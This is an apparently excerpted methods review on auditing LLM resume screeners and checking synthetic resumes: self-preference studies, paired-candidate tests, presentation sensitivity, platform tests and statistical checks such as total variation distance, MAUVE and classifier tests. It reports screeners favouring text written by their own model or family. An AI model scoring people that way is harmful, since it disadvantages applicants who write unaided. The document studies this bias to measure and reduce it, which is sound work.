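Xu and colleagues also simulated the selection of candidates for interview, running 30 rounds for each of the 24 fields. Each round had five candidates, and each candidate entered twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the screener. The screener, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA 3.3 70B, then picked four of the ten entries.

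A screener with no preference would pick two entries of each kind on average, but entries with the screener's own text had an advantage in every field. Averaged over the three screeners, this advantage ranged from 23 to 60 percentage points. It was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If these are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means about 3.2 places for model-written summaries and 0.8 for human ones. Xu and colleagues describe applicants who use the screener's model as 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist, but a split of 3.2 to 0.8 would make them four times as likely.

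No round included text from a third model. The simulation therefore measures the disadvantage of writing a summary unaided, and it can't show whether applicants gain by guessing which model the employer uses.

Instructions can reduce the preference. When Xu and colleagues told the screeners not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's gap over human writers fell from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA's from 79 to 30. Adding two small LLaMA models and taking a majority vote lowered GPT-4o's gap to 30. But those small models had little preference either way, and adding two voters choosing at random would halve any gap, including a justified preference for the better candidate.

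### Pairs in which one candidate is better

In February 2026, Castleman and colleagues tested whether a screener can find the better of two candidates when the same model wrote both resumes. They made both resumes from a base resume that meets only the job's requirements, removing k required qualifications for the weaker candidate and adding k preferred ones for the stronger. With k = 1, the weaker candidate might lack SQL and the stronger one might have a master's degree.

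Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of resumes, with instructions to keep the same number of jobs as the base resume and stay within 10 percent of its length. The researchers read 80 pairs, including some that differed only in wording, and removed four with minor errors. They also dropped pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters. The screener could choose either candidate or abstain.

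Even so, a pair may not differ exactly as planned. In one published example, the second version of a product manager's resume adds a computer science degree and experience with AI tools. To make room, the generator removed a line about managing budgets and service agreements with suppliers. The second candidate has more of the listed qualifications, but a recruiter could reasonably value the experience that was deleted.

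The table gives the percentage of pairs in which six of the nine screeners chose the better candidate, by generator.

| Screener | k = 1, Claude | k = 1, Gemini | k = 2, Claude | k = 2, Gemini | k = 3, Claude | k = 3, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 67 | 74 | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 59 | 74 | 90 | 86 | 97 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66 | 73 | 84 | 93 | 91 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 88 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
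| GPT-5 | 83 | 90 | 93 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

All nine screeners did better on Gemini's resumes than on Claude's when the candidates differed by one or two qualifications. The gap averaged about 7 points for one qualification (k = 1) and 6 for two (k = 2). Self-preference does not explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 also did better on Gemini's resumes than on its own. At k = 1 its gap was 6 points, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude may have worked the changes into the text less visibly, but Castleman and colleagues did not test why its pairs were harder.

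The choice of generator can change the conclusion of an audit. At k = 2, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B are both 74 percent accurate on Claude's resumes, but on Gemini's, GPT-4o-mini is 90 percent accurate and Llama 3.1 8B is 77 percent accurate. If an employer required 95 percent accuracy at k = 2, GPT-5 and three other screeners would fail on Claude's set and pass on Gemini's. Castleman and colleagues recommend using more than one generator for this reason.

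The researchers also tested whether screeners abstain when two candidates are equally qualified. The generator reworded a resume without changing its qualifications, and the researchers added different names, or awards that suggested race and gender. On software engineering resumes, GPT-5 abstained in 98 percent of pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 72 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 percent. When the signal was an award or a role in an organisation, screeners wrongly chose White men in 14 percent of pairs, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups. The signals may explain part of that difference, since one White man's award came from a "European Men's Professional Association", an unusual entry for an American resume.

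To check the method on human writing, Castleman and colleagues took anonymised resumes from a Reddit forum where job seekers ask for advice. On the software engineering resumes, the share of correct choices was on average 0.09 lower than on the fully generated ones. It fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for GPT-5 and from 0.72 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B, but stayed about the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share of abstentions rose by 0.10, so the drop came mostly from more abstentions rather than more wrong choices.

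People originally wrote these resumes, but the researchers added any missing requirements, added or removed k qualifications, and reworded the result. They kept any other experience the applicant listed, which may have made the difference between two candidates harder to see. The comparison therefore reflects the content of real careers better than the way people write.

### How the two results fit together

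Xu and colleagues compared two writers describing one candidate, while Castleman and colleagues compared two candidates described by one writer. Suppose a screener gives a candidate q points for qualifications and adds a bonus b to any text by its own model. A better candidate earns d more points. The difference in scores is then:

- **One candidate, two writers:** (q + b) − q = b
- **Two candidates, one writer:** (q + d + b) − (q + b) = d
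- **Weaker candidate with the bonus, stronger candidate without it:** (q + b) − (q + d) = b − d

The bonus determines the result of the first comparison and cancels out in the second. A screener can therefore strongly prefer its own writing and still be no more accurate on resumes it wrote. In the third comparison, a bonus of 5 points would put the weaker candidate ahead of one who is 3 points better. Neither study tested pairs like this, but employers see them whenever some applicants use a model and others don't.

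A researcher can avoid the third case by having the same generator write all the resumes that the screener compares with each other. The researcher can still use two generators, as long as each writes complete pairs or shortlists. The ManpowerGroup team's advice to use a generator and a screener from different model families also helps, but it does not remove a general bias toward model-written text. It also would not have made Claude's pairs any easier for GPT-4o-mini, since the two models already come from different companies.

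The size of the bonus on a full resume is uncertain because Xu and colleagues' screeners read only the summaries. Castleman and colleagues found 28 pairs in which the added or removed qualification appeared only in the summary. Their screeners got 66 percent of these right, compared with 83 percent when the change was in the body of the resume. The sample is small, and most of these qualifications were soft skills such as curiosity, which are harder to assess anyway, but a preference about summaries may matter less when the screener can also read about the candidate's jobs.

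### Sensitivity to presentation

Generators also differ in layout, length and tone, and screeners can react to all of these. Chen and Xiao (2026) measured the reaction in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote profiles of 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates in each. They presented each profile as an ordinary resume with bullet points and in four other ways:

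- with repetitive summary language added
- as paragraphs instead of bullet points
- in the polished style of AI-assisted writing
- with the kind of disorder that software creates when it extracts text from a file

A program checked that each version kept the same facts and added no relevant skills, and rejected 5 of the 510. Six small openly available models then scored the resumes one at a time. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of two candidates, changed how both resumes were presented, and checked whether the same candidate still scored higher. The result changed in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model did the scoring.

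Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate model, scoring the stronger candidate higher in 78 percent of pairs, but changing the presentation still altered 29.6 percent of its decisions. Some of those changes may have corrected a mistake, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead also counts as a change, so the 29.6 percent measures how unstable the decisions are rather than how often they are wrong.

The disordered layout changed 47 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, the polished style 40 percent and the repetitive language 25 percent. That order may not apply to other screeners, because Qwen2.5-7B identified the stronger candidate only slightly more often than chance. All six models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger current models may change their decisions less often.

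If two language models turn the same facts into resumes, one may use short bullet points and the other polished paragraphs. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that some screeners would then rank the same candidates differently. This can happen even if the candidates' attributes match the target distribution perfectly.

### Two hiring platforms

Commercial screening software can react just as strongly. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. Two staff members each wrote a CV for one of the group's past job openings, legal officer or technologist, then had ChatGPT write another from their work history. They submitted each CV to ten identical job listings.

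On Talenteria, the human technologist CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10. The ChatGPT version scored 4.57, with one score of 4.4. On Manatal, the human version scored 28 percent in eight of ten attempts, while the ChatGPT version received scores as different as 55 and 78 percent. The ChatGPT version's education section listed no qualification, only the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]".

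Scores for the same CV also varied considerably. On Talenteria, the human-written legal officer CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23, so with a pass mark of 6 it could pass or fail. For the technologist role, however, the lowest Talenteria score for ChatGPT's CV was above the highest for the human-written one, so chance variation does not explain that gap.

The ChatGPT and human CVs differed in more than authorship. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the prompt to ChatGPT included the entire job listing, and the human CVs were "bare-bones". ChatGPT could therefore repeat the employer's words. Privacy International suggests that keyword matching may explain the ChatGPT CVs' higher scores. Talenteria (2026) similarly replied that a CV tailored to the job description may seem a closer match because it contains more of the same terms, and that the system does not deliberately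 favour AI-written CVs.

Self-preference could also have contributed, since Talenteria was using an OpenAI model at the time and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The experiment can't separate the two causes. A CV that ChatGPT wrote without the job listing, or one that a person wrote with it, would have helped to distinguish them. Researchers who generate resumes must also decide whether to include the job description in the prompt. If they do, the generator may copy its phrases, and the screener may reward the copying instead of the qualifications.

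### When related models write, label and screen

Some tests also need a correct answer for each resume, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". When no recruiter's decision is available, researchers sometimes have a language model supply the answer. The screener's accuracy is then how often it agrees with that model.

In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) studied resume screening for Japanese graduate jobs. They collected 1,655 real resumes from a job-hunting site. Because employers keep their evaluations confidential, the researchers had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3) label each resume as high or low quality. The models disagreed on 39 percent of the resumes.

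The openly available model Qwen3-8B then screened the same resumes. Its accuracy was 61 percent measured against GPT-5.2's labels, 67 percent against o3's and 86 percent against GPT-5.1's. Only the labels changed, so they account for the 25-point range. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores for content, structure and language, so a screener that approved nearly every resume would match its labels most of the time.

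Giving Qwen3-8B a few examples with the labeller's verdicts raised its best accuracy to 67, 72 and 87 percent respectively. The examples taught it each labeller's preferences, which is useful if the labeller judges as a recruiter would. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima acknowledge that real recruiters may apply different standards.

Shared mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the labels and the screener are each correct on 80 percent of resumes. If their mistakes are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of resumes, so the screener's measured accuracy is 68 percent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the screener's measured accuracy is 100 percent, although its true accuracy is still 80 percent.

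Models from one developer are likely to share some mistakes, because they often share training data and methods. Before it saw any examples, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-5.2 in 61 percent of cases, while GPT-5-mini did so in 69 percent. GPT-5-mini may be better at screening, or it may just be more similar to GPT-5.2, and we can't tell which from GPT-5.2's labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which models favoured text from their own family, so using a different model from the generator's family does not make the screener independent.

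*AutoScreen-FW* at least used resumes written by people with no connection to the labeller. If related models write, label and screen the resumes, all three steps can favour the same habits. For example, the generator might add a figure to every achievement, and the labeller and screener might both treat figures as a sign of quality. The screener would then score high accuracy on the test, even though nobody had checked whether the figures matter for the job.

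Building the correct answer into the resumes avoids much of this, as Castleman and colleagues did with their lists of qualifications. Roy and colleagues used a similar construction for their resumes, which GPT-5.6 wrote, and screened them with MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is also an OpenAI model, so some family overlap remains, but the better candidate is determined by how the resumes were built rather than by a model's judgment.

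### Publishing the resumes as well as the prompts

The name "GPT-4o" covers several dated versions released by OpenAI. Cruz and colleagues, for example, specified the one from August 2024. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw a version at any time, so anyone who wants to repeat a GPT-4o study should check OpenAI's current list of models before planning the work. Researchers who use an openly available model can keep a copy of it.

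Screeners change too. Talenteria used models from the GPT-4 generation during Privacy International's test and had moved to the GPT-5 family by the time it replied. It releases a new version of its product about once a month. Reports of results should therefore include the test date and the exact versions of the model that wrote the resumes and the model that screened them. *AutoScreen-FW* gives exact versions, such as "GPT-5.2-2025-12-11".

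Even with the exact model version and the published prompt, a researcher can't recover the resumes, because the generator produces different words each time. If that version is no longer available, the researcher also has to use another generator. Suppose an audit finds that GPT-4o-mini picks the better candidate in 74 percent of pairs, and a later audit with the same prompts finds 90 percent. The screener may have improved, or the second team may have generated its resumes with Gemini where the first used Claude. If the second team had the original resumes, it could run the screener on them to find out.

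Published resumes also let readers look for mistakes they couldn't find from the prompt, such as the product manager's missing line about budgets. But if developers later train on those resumes, they may contaminate the test. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing the resumes behind each reported result and generating a fresh set for each new test. As a rough check, they can run a new screener on both sets. If the same version of the generator wrote both sets and the screener does much better on the published one, it may have been trained on those resumes.

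## How do researchers check that generated resumes match the intended distribution?

A researcher who has the resumes, not just the prompt, can count how many show a master's degree or a career gap. To judge whether the resumes match the intended distribution, the researcher also needs to decide what those counts should be.

### Choosing a target

The intended distribution might describe the people who apply for a particular job, everyone who works in that occupation, or a designed mix that matches no real group. An employer who wants to predict how a screener will treat next month's applicants needs resumes that resemble those applicants. Data on applicants are hard to get, so researchers may use data on workers instead. *PopResume* sampled only employed people, on the grounds that they are plausible applicants. Unemployed people also apply for jobs, and they probably have more career gaps.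 A set of resumes can therefore closely match the employed population but have too few career gaps to represent applicants.

Saldivar and colleagues used the people who donated CVs as their target distribution. The donors resembled the European workforce in age and gender, but too many worked in computing, engineering and office jobs, perhaps because the donation campaign recruited online. Disabled people and ethnic minorities were also overrepresented. Synthetic CVs that matched the donors perfectly would have the same imbalances.

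Some intended distributions are deliberately unrealistic. Tan and colleagues told their generator not to write a "superstar" candidate. Every candidate had to have less experience than the job required, lack one important secondary skill and come from a different industry. They wanted to keep scores below the top of the scale, because a screener can't rate one variant above another if both get the maximum score. Real applicants do not all share the same three weaknesses, so there is little point in comparing these resumes with real ones. Researchers should instead check that every resume has all three weaknesses.

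D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, also recommend checking synthetic survey answers for the properties that the intended use depends on. They gave four language models the profiles of real people who had answered a 2024 European survey about AI, and compared the models' answers with the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual people's answers, but other models sometimes reproduced the spread of answers better. The researchers argue against combining such results into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs.

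A test that only swaps the names on otherwise identical resumes can work even if those resumes are unlike the ones in the target population. But an estimate of how many women a screener would reject needs resumes in which gender, experience and career gaps occur together as often as they do in that population.

### Does the text keep the requested attributes?

If a program chose the attributes and a language model wrote the text, the researcher can extract the attributes from the finished resumes and compare them with the program's list. Another language model can do the extraction. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* used a prompt that told the model to extract basic information only if the resume clearly stated it, and not to infer it from work experience or place of origin. Without this instruction, the model may fill in details that the generator left out. For example, if a payroll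 clerk's resume omits an associate degree that was on the program's list, the model may infer the degree anyway, since many payroll clerks have one.

Researchers should count omissions and inventions separately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 resumes should show a career gap, and the extraction finds one in 140 of those 200 and in 16 of the other 800. The generator has dropped 30 percent of the intended gaps, even though overall accuracy is 92.4 percent (76 errors in 1,000 resumes). Calculating the omission rate separately for women and men shows whether the generator drops more gaps from one group's resumes.

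A program can check whether a resume follows fixed rules, with no need for an extraction model. Yang and colleagues checked that every section of a resume was present, that the dates were consistent and that the required skills appeared. Researchers often report the violation rate, which is the number of failed checks divided by the total number of checks.

The extraction model also makes mistakes, so a person has to read a sample of resumes and compare them with the model's output. Even if the person finds no errors in 100 resumes, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

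### Single attributes

Once the researcher knows what the resumes contain, the simplest comparison takes one attribute at a time. For categories, such as the highest degree, the usual measure is the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ | target share − generated share |

The sum runs over all the categories. For example:

| Highest degree | Target (%) | Generated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
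| None | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Bachelor's | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Postgraduate | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and half of that is 0.30, which means that 30 percent of the generated resumes would have to change category to match the target. All of these would have to change from listing a bachelor's degree to not listing one. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced resume counts twice, once in the category with too many and once in the category with too few.

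Even a perfect sampler rarely produces a distance of exactly 0. With this target, sets of 1,000 independent random draws would have an average distance of about 0.017, and sets of 100 about 0.055. A distance of 0.05 is therefore normal for 100 resumes but a clear sign of a mismatch for 1,000.

The total variation distance ignores the order of the categories, so turning a candidate without a degree into one with a doctorate counts no more than giving them a bachelor's degree. For numbers, such as years of experience, researchers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If half of the target candidates have at most five years of experience but 80 percent of the generated ones do, the distance is at least 0.30.

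Researchers have to compare more than averages, because two sets of resumes can have the same average experience even if one has no beginners and no veterans. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found a similar problem when language models simulated shoppers. Several models reproduced which combinations of brand and promotion people found attractive, but none matched the distribution of quantities bought as well as a simple statistical baseline did.

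Saldivar and colleagues compared seven attributes of their synthetic and donated CVs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The scores ranged from 0.01 for gender to 0.25 for LGBTQ+ status, and years of experience scored 0.22. The researchers describe the distributions as fairly similar, but they do not report what score two random samples of donated CVs would get, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.22 is a real mismatch. Their charts also leave out job sectors that appear only among the donated CVs, which makes the match look better than it is.

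### Combinations of attributes

Every single attribute can match while the combinations are wrong. Suppose the target has 1,000 candidates, half of them women, and career gaps are three times as common among women as among men:

| | Target | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a gap | 150 | 100 |
| Women without a gap | 350 | 400 |
| Men with a gap | 50 | 100 |
| Men without a gap | 450 | 400 |

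Both sets have 500 women and 200 candidates with gaps, so the total variation distance between them is 0 for both gender and gaps. The distance for the four combinations of gender and gap status is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

This error could change the result of an audit. If a screener takes off 5 points for a gap, women in the target population lose 1.5 points on average and men lose 0.5, a difference of 1 point. In the generated set, both lose 1 point on average, so the audit would show no difference.

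*PopResume* preserves the links between attributes, so it can separate the part of a score gap that comes through education and experience from the part that comes through names and addresses. Both parts were statistically significant in 53 of its 120 evaluations of screeners. If a generator gives women and men the same distribution of education and experience, the first part is zero whatever the screener does.

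Checking pairs of attributes is standard in research on synthetic tables. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), for example, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and total variation distances for single columns, correlations for pairs of numbers and joint frequencies for pairs of categories. Generated data can reproduce the pattern of correlations but get their strength wrong. If three pairs of attributes have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the real data and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the generated data, the pattern matches perfectly, but each correlation is half as strong as it should be. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore measures the pattern and the size of the errors separately.

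Pairs of attributes can match the intended distribution even when larger combinations do not. Ten attributes with three values each have only 45 pairs of attributes but 59,049 full combinations of values, far more than the number of resumes in most sets. Researchers can't compare frequencies for all of these combinations, but they can measure how close each real person is to the nearest generated person.

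Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, did this for two American surveys. Language models answered 100 questions in the role of people with given demographic attributes. For each real respondent, the researchers found the most similar generated one, took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for real respondents compared with one another:

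coverage gap = 95th percentile of distance (real to nearest generated) ÷ 95th percentile of distance (real to nearest other real)

A ratio of about 1 means the generated people are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be. On the World Values Survey, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer at its real frequency but ignored all links between answers did better, at 1.16. A statistical model that also reproduced the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04. These two baselines had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same respondents used in the comparison.

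When the researchers corrected the models' answers so that each question had the right distribution, their ratios fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, but most of the gap remained. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the smaller models in some settings, but no model in any setting beat the baseline that reproduced pairs.

Running the comparison in the other direction, from each generated person to the nearest real one, shows what kind of error a model makes. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72, which means its respondents stayed close to typical people and did not include unusual ones. On the other survey, about American elections, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21, which means some of its respondents combined answers in ways that hardly any real person did.

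Kumagae and Kaneko also found that, on a common summary of correlations, the independent-answer program scored about as well as one half of the real respondents did when compared with the other half, so that summary would not have revealed the problem. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for experiments in which people choose between profiles with several attributes. Language models matched how often people chose each attribute but did not consistently match the combinations. Neither study used resumes, but a researcher can calculate the same distances from degrees, years of experience and career gaps.

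### Can a classifier tell generated resumes from real ones?

All of these checks depend on the researcher's list of attributes. A classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to list. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the real resumes 0 and the same number of generated ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
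3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If real and generated resumes come from the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. On n held-out resumes, half of them real, chance accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard error of √(1/(4n)), or 0.025 for 400 resumes. An accuracy of 0.6 is then four standard errors above chance, and a result that high or higher would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests.

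Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on research papers, with 138 to 394 held out. When the two samples covered different topics, a small neural network detected the difference in nearly every trial. When both samples came from the same topic, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2 percent of trials.

A classifier could probably tell generated resumes from real ones, because classifiers are good at recognising the style of language models. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports accuracies of 95 percent for British texts and 97 percent for Swedish ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used a simple classifier based only on linguistic features. In every type of text tested, the classifier rated a model's text as more likely to be machine-written than a person's text over 90 percent of the time.

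The researcher therefore needs to know what the classifier relied on. A difference in date format may not matter to a screener, but an absence of short jobs means the test data lack a group of applicants. A simple classifier gives each feature a weight that the researcher can read, as in the German study of gendered wording. Training a second classifier on the extracted attributes alone also helps. If the full-text classifier reaches 95 percent accuracy and the attribute classifier stays near 50, the problem is probably style and not the mix of candidates.

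The real resumes can also cause errors. If they all come from software engineers and the generated ones cover many occupations, the classifier will learn to recognise software engineers. Recently collected resumes may also contain text written by language models, since applicants use them too. If the classifier then fails to separate the two sets, the reason may only be that models wrote both.

The method also leaves less data for testing, because resumes in the training set cannot be used to measure accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls it unsuitable for small data sets for this reason. Researchers who study hiring often have only a few hundred real resumes.

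### Is the text varied enough?

A classifier's accuracy does not show whether generated resumes include strange text or leave out ordinary human variety. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of the same name, designed for generated text in general, that accounts for both errors. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A program then groups all the texts, real and generated, into clusters. For each cluster, P is the share of all real texts that fall in it, and Q is the share of all generated texts that do.

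The program compares P and Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P | Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q)

The divergence KL(P | Q), where P is the distribution of real texts and Q that of generated ones, becomes infinite if a cluster contains real texts but no generated ones. For example, a set of generated resumes with no career changers could have an infinite divergence however good the rest was. MAUVE avoids this by comparing P and Q with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. KL(Q | R) is large when the generator writes texts that people seldom write, and KL(P | R) is large when it misses texts that people do write. Trying many values of λ gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. A score of 1 means P and Q are identical.

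Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on web pages, news and stories generated by older models such as GPT-2, with 5,000 generated texts for each task. The scores agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did, and they changed little with different embeddings and clusters. Resumes could be harder to check, because an embedding may place two resumes very close together if they differ only in graduation year, 1994 or 2014, even though a screener can estimate the applicant's age from that year. A cluster of nurses may also contain 300 real resumes, 20 of them from people who retrained in their forties. If none of the generated resumes describe such a person, the share of generated resumes in each cluster can still match the share of real ones exactly.

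Researchers can measure variety without any real resumes by averaging the similarity between all pairs of generated ones. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. A high average suggests the resumes repeat one another, but very different sets can have the same average. For example, a set of 100 might contain 50 copies of one resume and 50 copies of another, with a similarity of 0.2 between the two. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,450 have a similarity of 1 and 2,500 have a similarity of 0.2, so the average is about 0.6. A set of 100 different resumes, each with a similarity of 0.6 to all the others, would have almost the same average.

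The goal is to match the variety found in real resumes for the same occupations, so the researcher needs to calculate this measure for those resumes too. More variety isn't always better, since a generator that listed medical school on plumbers' resumes would also score well.

Another measure, Distinct-N, divides the number of different N-word sequences in a collection by the total number of N-word sequences. It falls as a collection grows, because common phrases recur, so researchers should compare sets of the same size. Yang and colleagues removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a quick method for finding texts that share many word sequences. Both methods measure the wording of resumes, not the careers they describe.

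### What human reviewers can and can't catch

People are good at finding contradictions within one resume, such as the mismatch in the payroll clerk's years of experience. They can also find changes that a program would miss, as Castleman and colleagues did when they read pairs of resumes.

People are much worse at telling whether a resume is real. The 300 crowdworkers who judged Saldivar and colleagues' CVs did little better than guessing. Each labelled ten CVs, and the median worker spent about 40 seconds per CV. For 442 of the 500 synthetic CVs (88 percent), at least one of three workers chose "real", which the researchers take as a sign of realism. But if three people flipped coins, at least one would choose "real" 87.5 percent of the time. The workers could not tell the difference, perhaps as much because they were inattentive or inexperienced as because the CVs were realistic. An experienced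 recruiter might have done better.

A reviewer cannot judge the distribution from a single resume. A resume with a bachelor's degree looks normal whether 45 or 75 percent of the set have one. Checking the percentage requires counting across the whole set, which a program does better than a reader.

Reviewers can also distort the distribution by removing resumes that look odd. Suppose 10 percent of real candidates have unusual careers, and the generator reproduces that share. If reviewers discard 60 percent of the unusual resumes and 10 percent of the ordinary ones, 40 unusual and 810 ordinary resumes remain out of every 1,000, and the unusual share falls to 4.7 percent. The coherence ratings that Saldivar and colleagues used to select CVs may have had this effect.

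Language models that review resumes may also equate "realistic" with "typical". Yang and colleagues had Claude and GPT score each other's resumes from 1 to 5 for realism, consistency and fit with the occupation. Whenever a resume scored below 4, the model that wrote it revised it using the feedback. This will catch some real mistakes, but if the reviewing model favors typical resumes, each revision also moves the set closer to the average career.

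Researchers can limit how much a manual review distorts the distribution by discarding only impossible resumes, such as one with a degree that ends before it begins, and keeping unusual ones. They should also publish the mix of attributes before and after the review, separately for each demographic group. If reviewers find career changes stranger in older candidates than in younger ones, and discard more of those resumes, the review will create a link between age and career path.

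### How much information near-copies add

A large set of resumes may contain few independent ones. Suppose a researcher makes 50 variants of each of 20 base resumes, 1,000 in all. Variants of the same base share a career and most of their wording, so a screener will tend to give them similar scores. The within-base correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two variants of one base are no more alike than any other two resumes, and 1 if they are the same. With m variants per base and n resumes in total, the effective sample size is:

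n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64. For estimating an average, such as the screener's mean score, these 1,000 resumes are about as informative as 64 independent ones. Making another 50 variants of each base, for a total of 2,000 resumes, would raise the figure only to 65. Writing 200 base resumes with five variants each would raise it to 455 and keep the total at 1,000.

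This calculation does not apply directly to the difference between two variants of the same base resume. Their similarity makes that difference easier to measure, because the shared career affects both scores and cancels out. But a researcher who finds a two-point gap between men's and women's names has found it on only 20 careers, and the gap could be different on others.

Near-copies also affect the classifier test, whose standard error of 0.025 assumes 400 independent texts. Suppose 200 of these texts are generated from 20 bases, and the classifier's correctness also has a within-base correlation of 0.3. Those 200 texts then provide about as much information as 54 independent texts, and the standard error rises to about 0.038. An accuracy of 60 percent is then 2.6 standard errors above chance instead of 4. Variants of one base must also stay on the same side of the split, as with the profiles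 in the German study.

Resumes that a model writes in one response may also depend on one another. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* found that samples from a single response often followed the order of the examples in the prompt. One model calculated how many times each item should appear and wrote that it should shuffle the list but could not.

### When a test finds no difference

A researcher who runs these tests and finds no significant difference has not shown that the resumes match the target. The sample may simply be too small. For the classifier test, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of detecting a real difference:

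power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5, n is the number of held-out texts, Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, and z is 1.645 for the usual 5 percent significance level. The table shows the result for several cases.

| Held-out texts | True accuracy 52% | True accuracy 55% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 26% | 64% |
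| 400 | 20% | 64% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 94% | over 99% |

With 400 texts, the test would fail to detect a true classifier accuracy of 55 percent about one time in three. A weak classifier may also score near 50 percent when a better one would find the difference.

For a single attribute, the researcher can report a confidence interval. Suppose the target is for 20 percent of resumes to show a career gap. If 20 of 100 generated resumes show one, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent. With 200 of 1,000, it runs from 17.5 to 22.5 percent. To claim a match, the researcher should first decide how large an error is acceptable for the audit, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. A tolerance of three percentage points would require about 700 independent resumes, even if the observed share were exactly 20 percent.

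Some published checks instead treat a high p-value as evidence of a match. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that typically accepts a column of data if a chi-squared test gives a p-value of at least 0.95. But when data come from exactly the right distribution, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 5 percent of such samples would pass. A small sample from a slightly wrong distribution would pass almost as often.

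### Checks that studies leave out

Zhang and colleagues also selected published methods to represent the main approaches, including eight for text and seven for tables, and recorded which properties each study measured in its experiments.

None of the eight text studies explicitly measured validity, though two partly covered it. In the survey, validity means that the output is well formed and obeys the stated constraints, so checking a resume for it would include checking the dates and the requested attributes. Only one of the eight studies explicitly tested whether its data overlapped with public benchmarks.

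Of the seven studies of tabular data, six explicitly measured the data's usefulness for training other models, and four measured how closely the data matched the real distribution. None explicitly measured diversity, and only two measured fairness between groups. Zhang and colleagues warn that the sample is meant for comparing approaches and can't show how common each omission is across the field. The studies also describe general methods rather than resume generators, and some of the text studies filter existing text instead of generating it, so there was less reason to check whether it was well formed.

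The missing diversity checks matter most for resumes, because language models tend to repeat common patterns and lose rare ones. To detect this loss, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting β-recall, the share of real records that fall within the region containing a chosen proportion, β, of the generated records. They also recommend reporting results for each subgroup, since an overall figure can hide the absence of a small group. If 30 of 1,000 real resumes come from people returning to work after a long illness, a generator that covers all the other resumes but none of these 30 would still have a recall of 97 percent.

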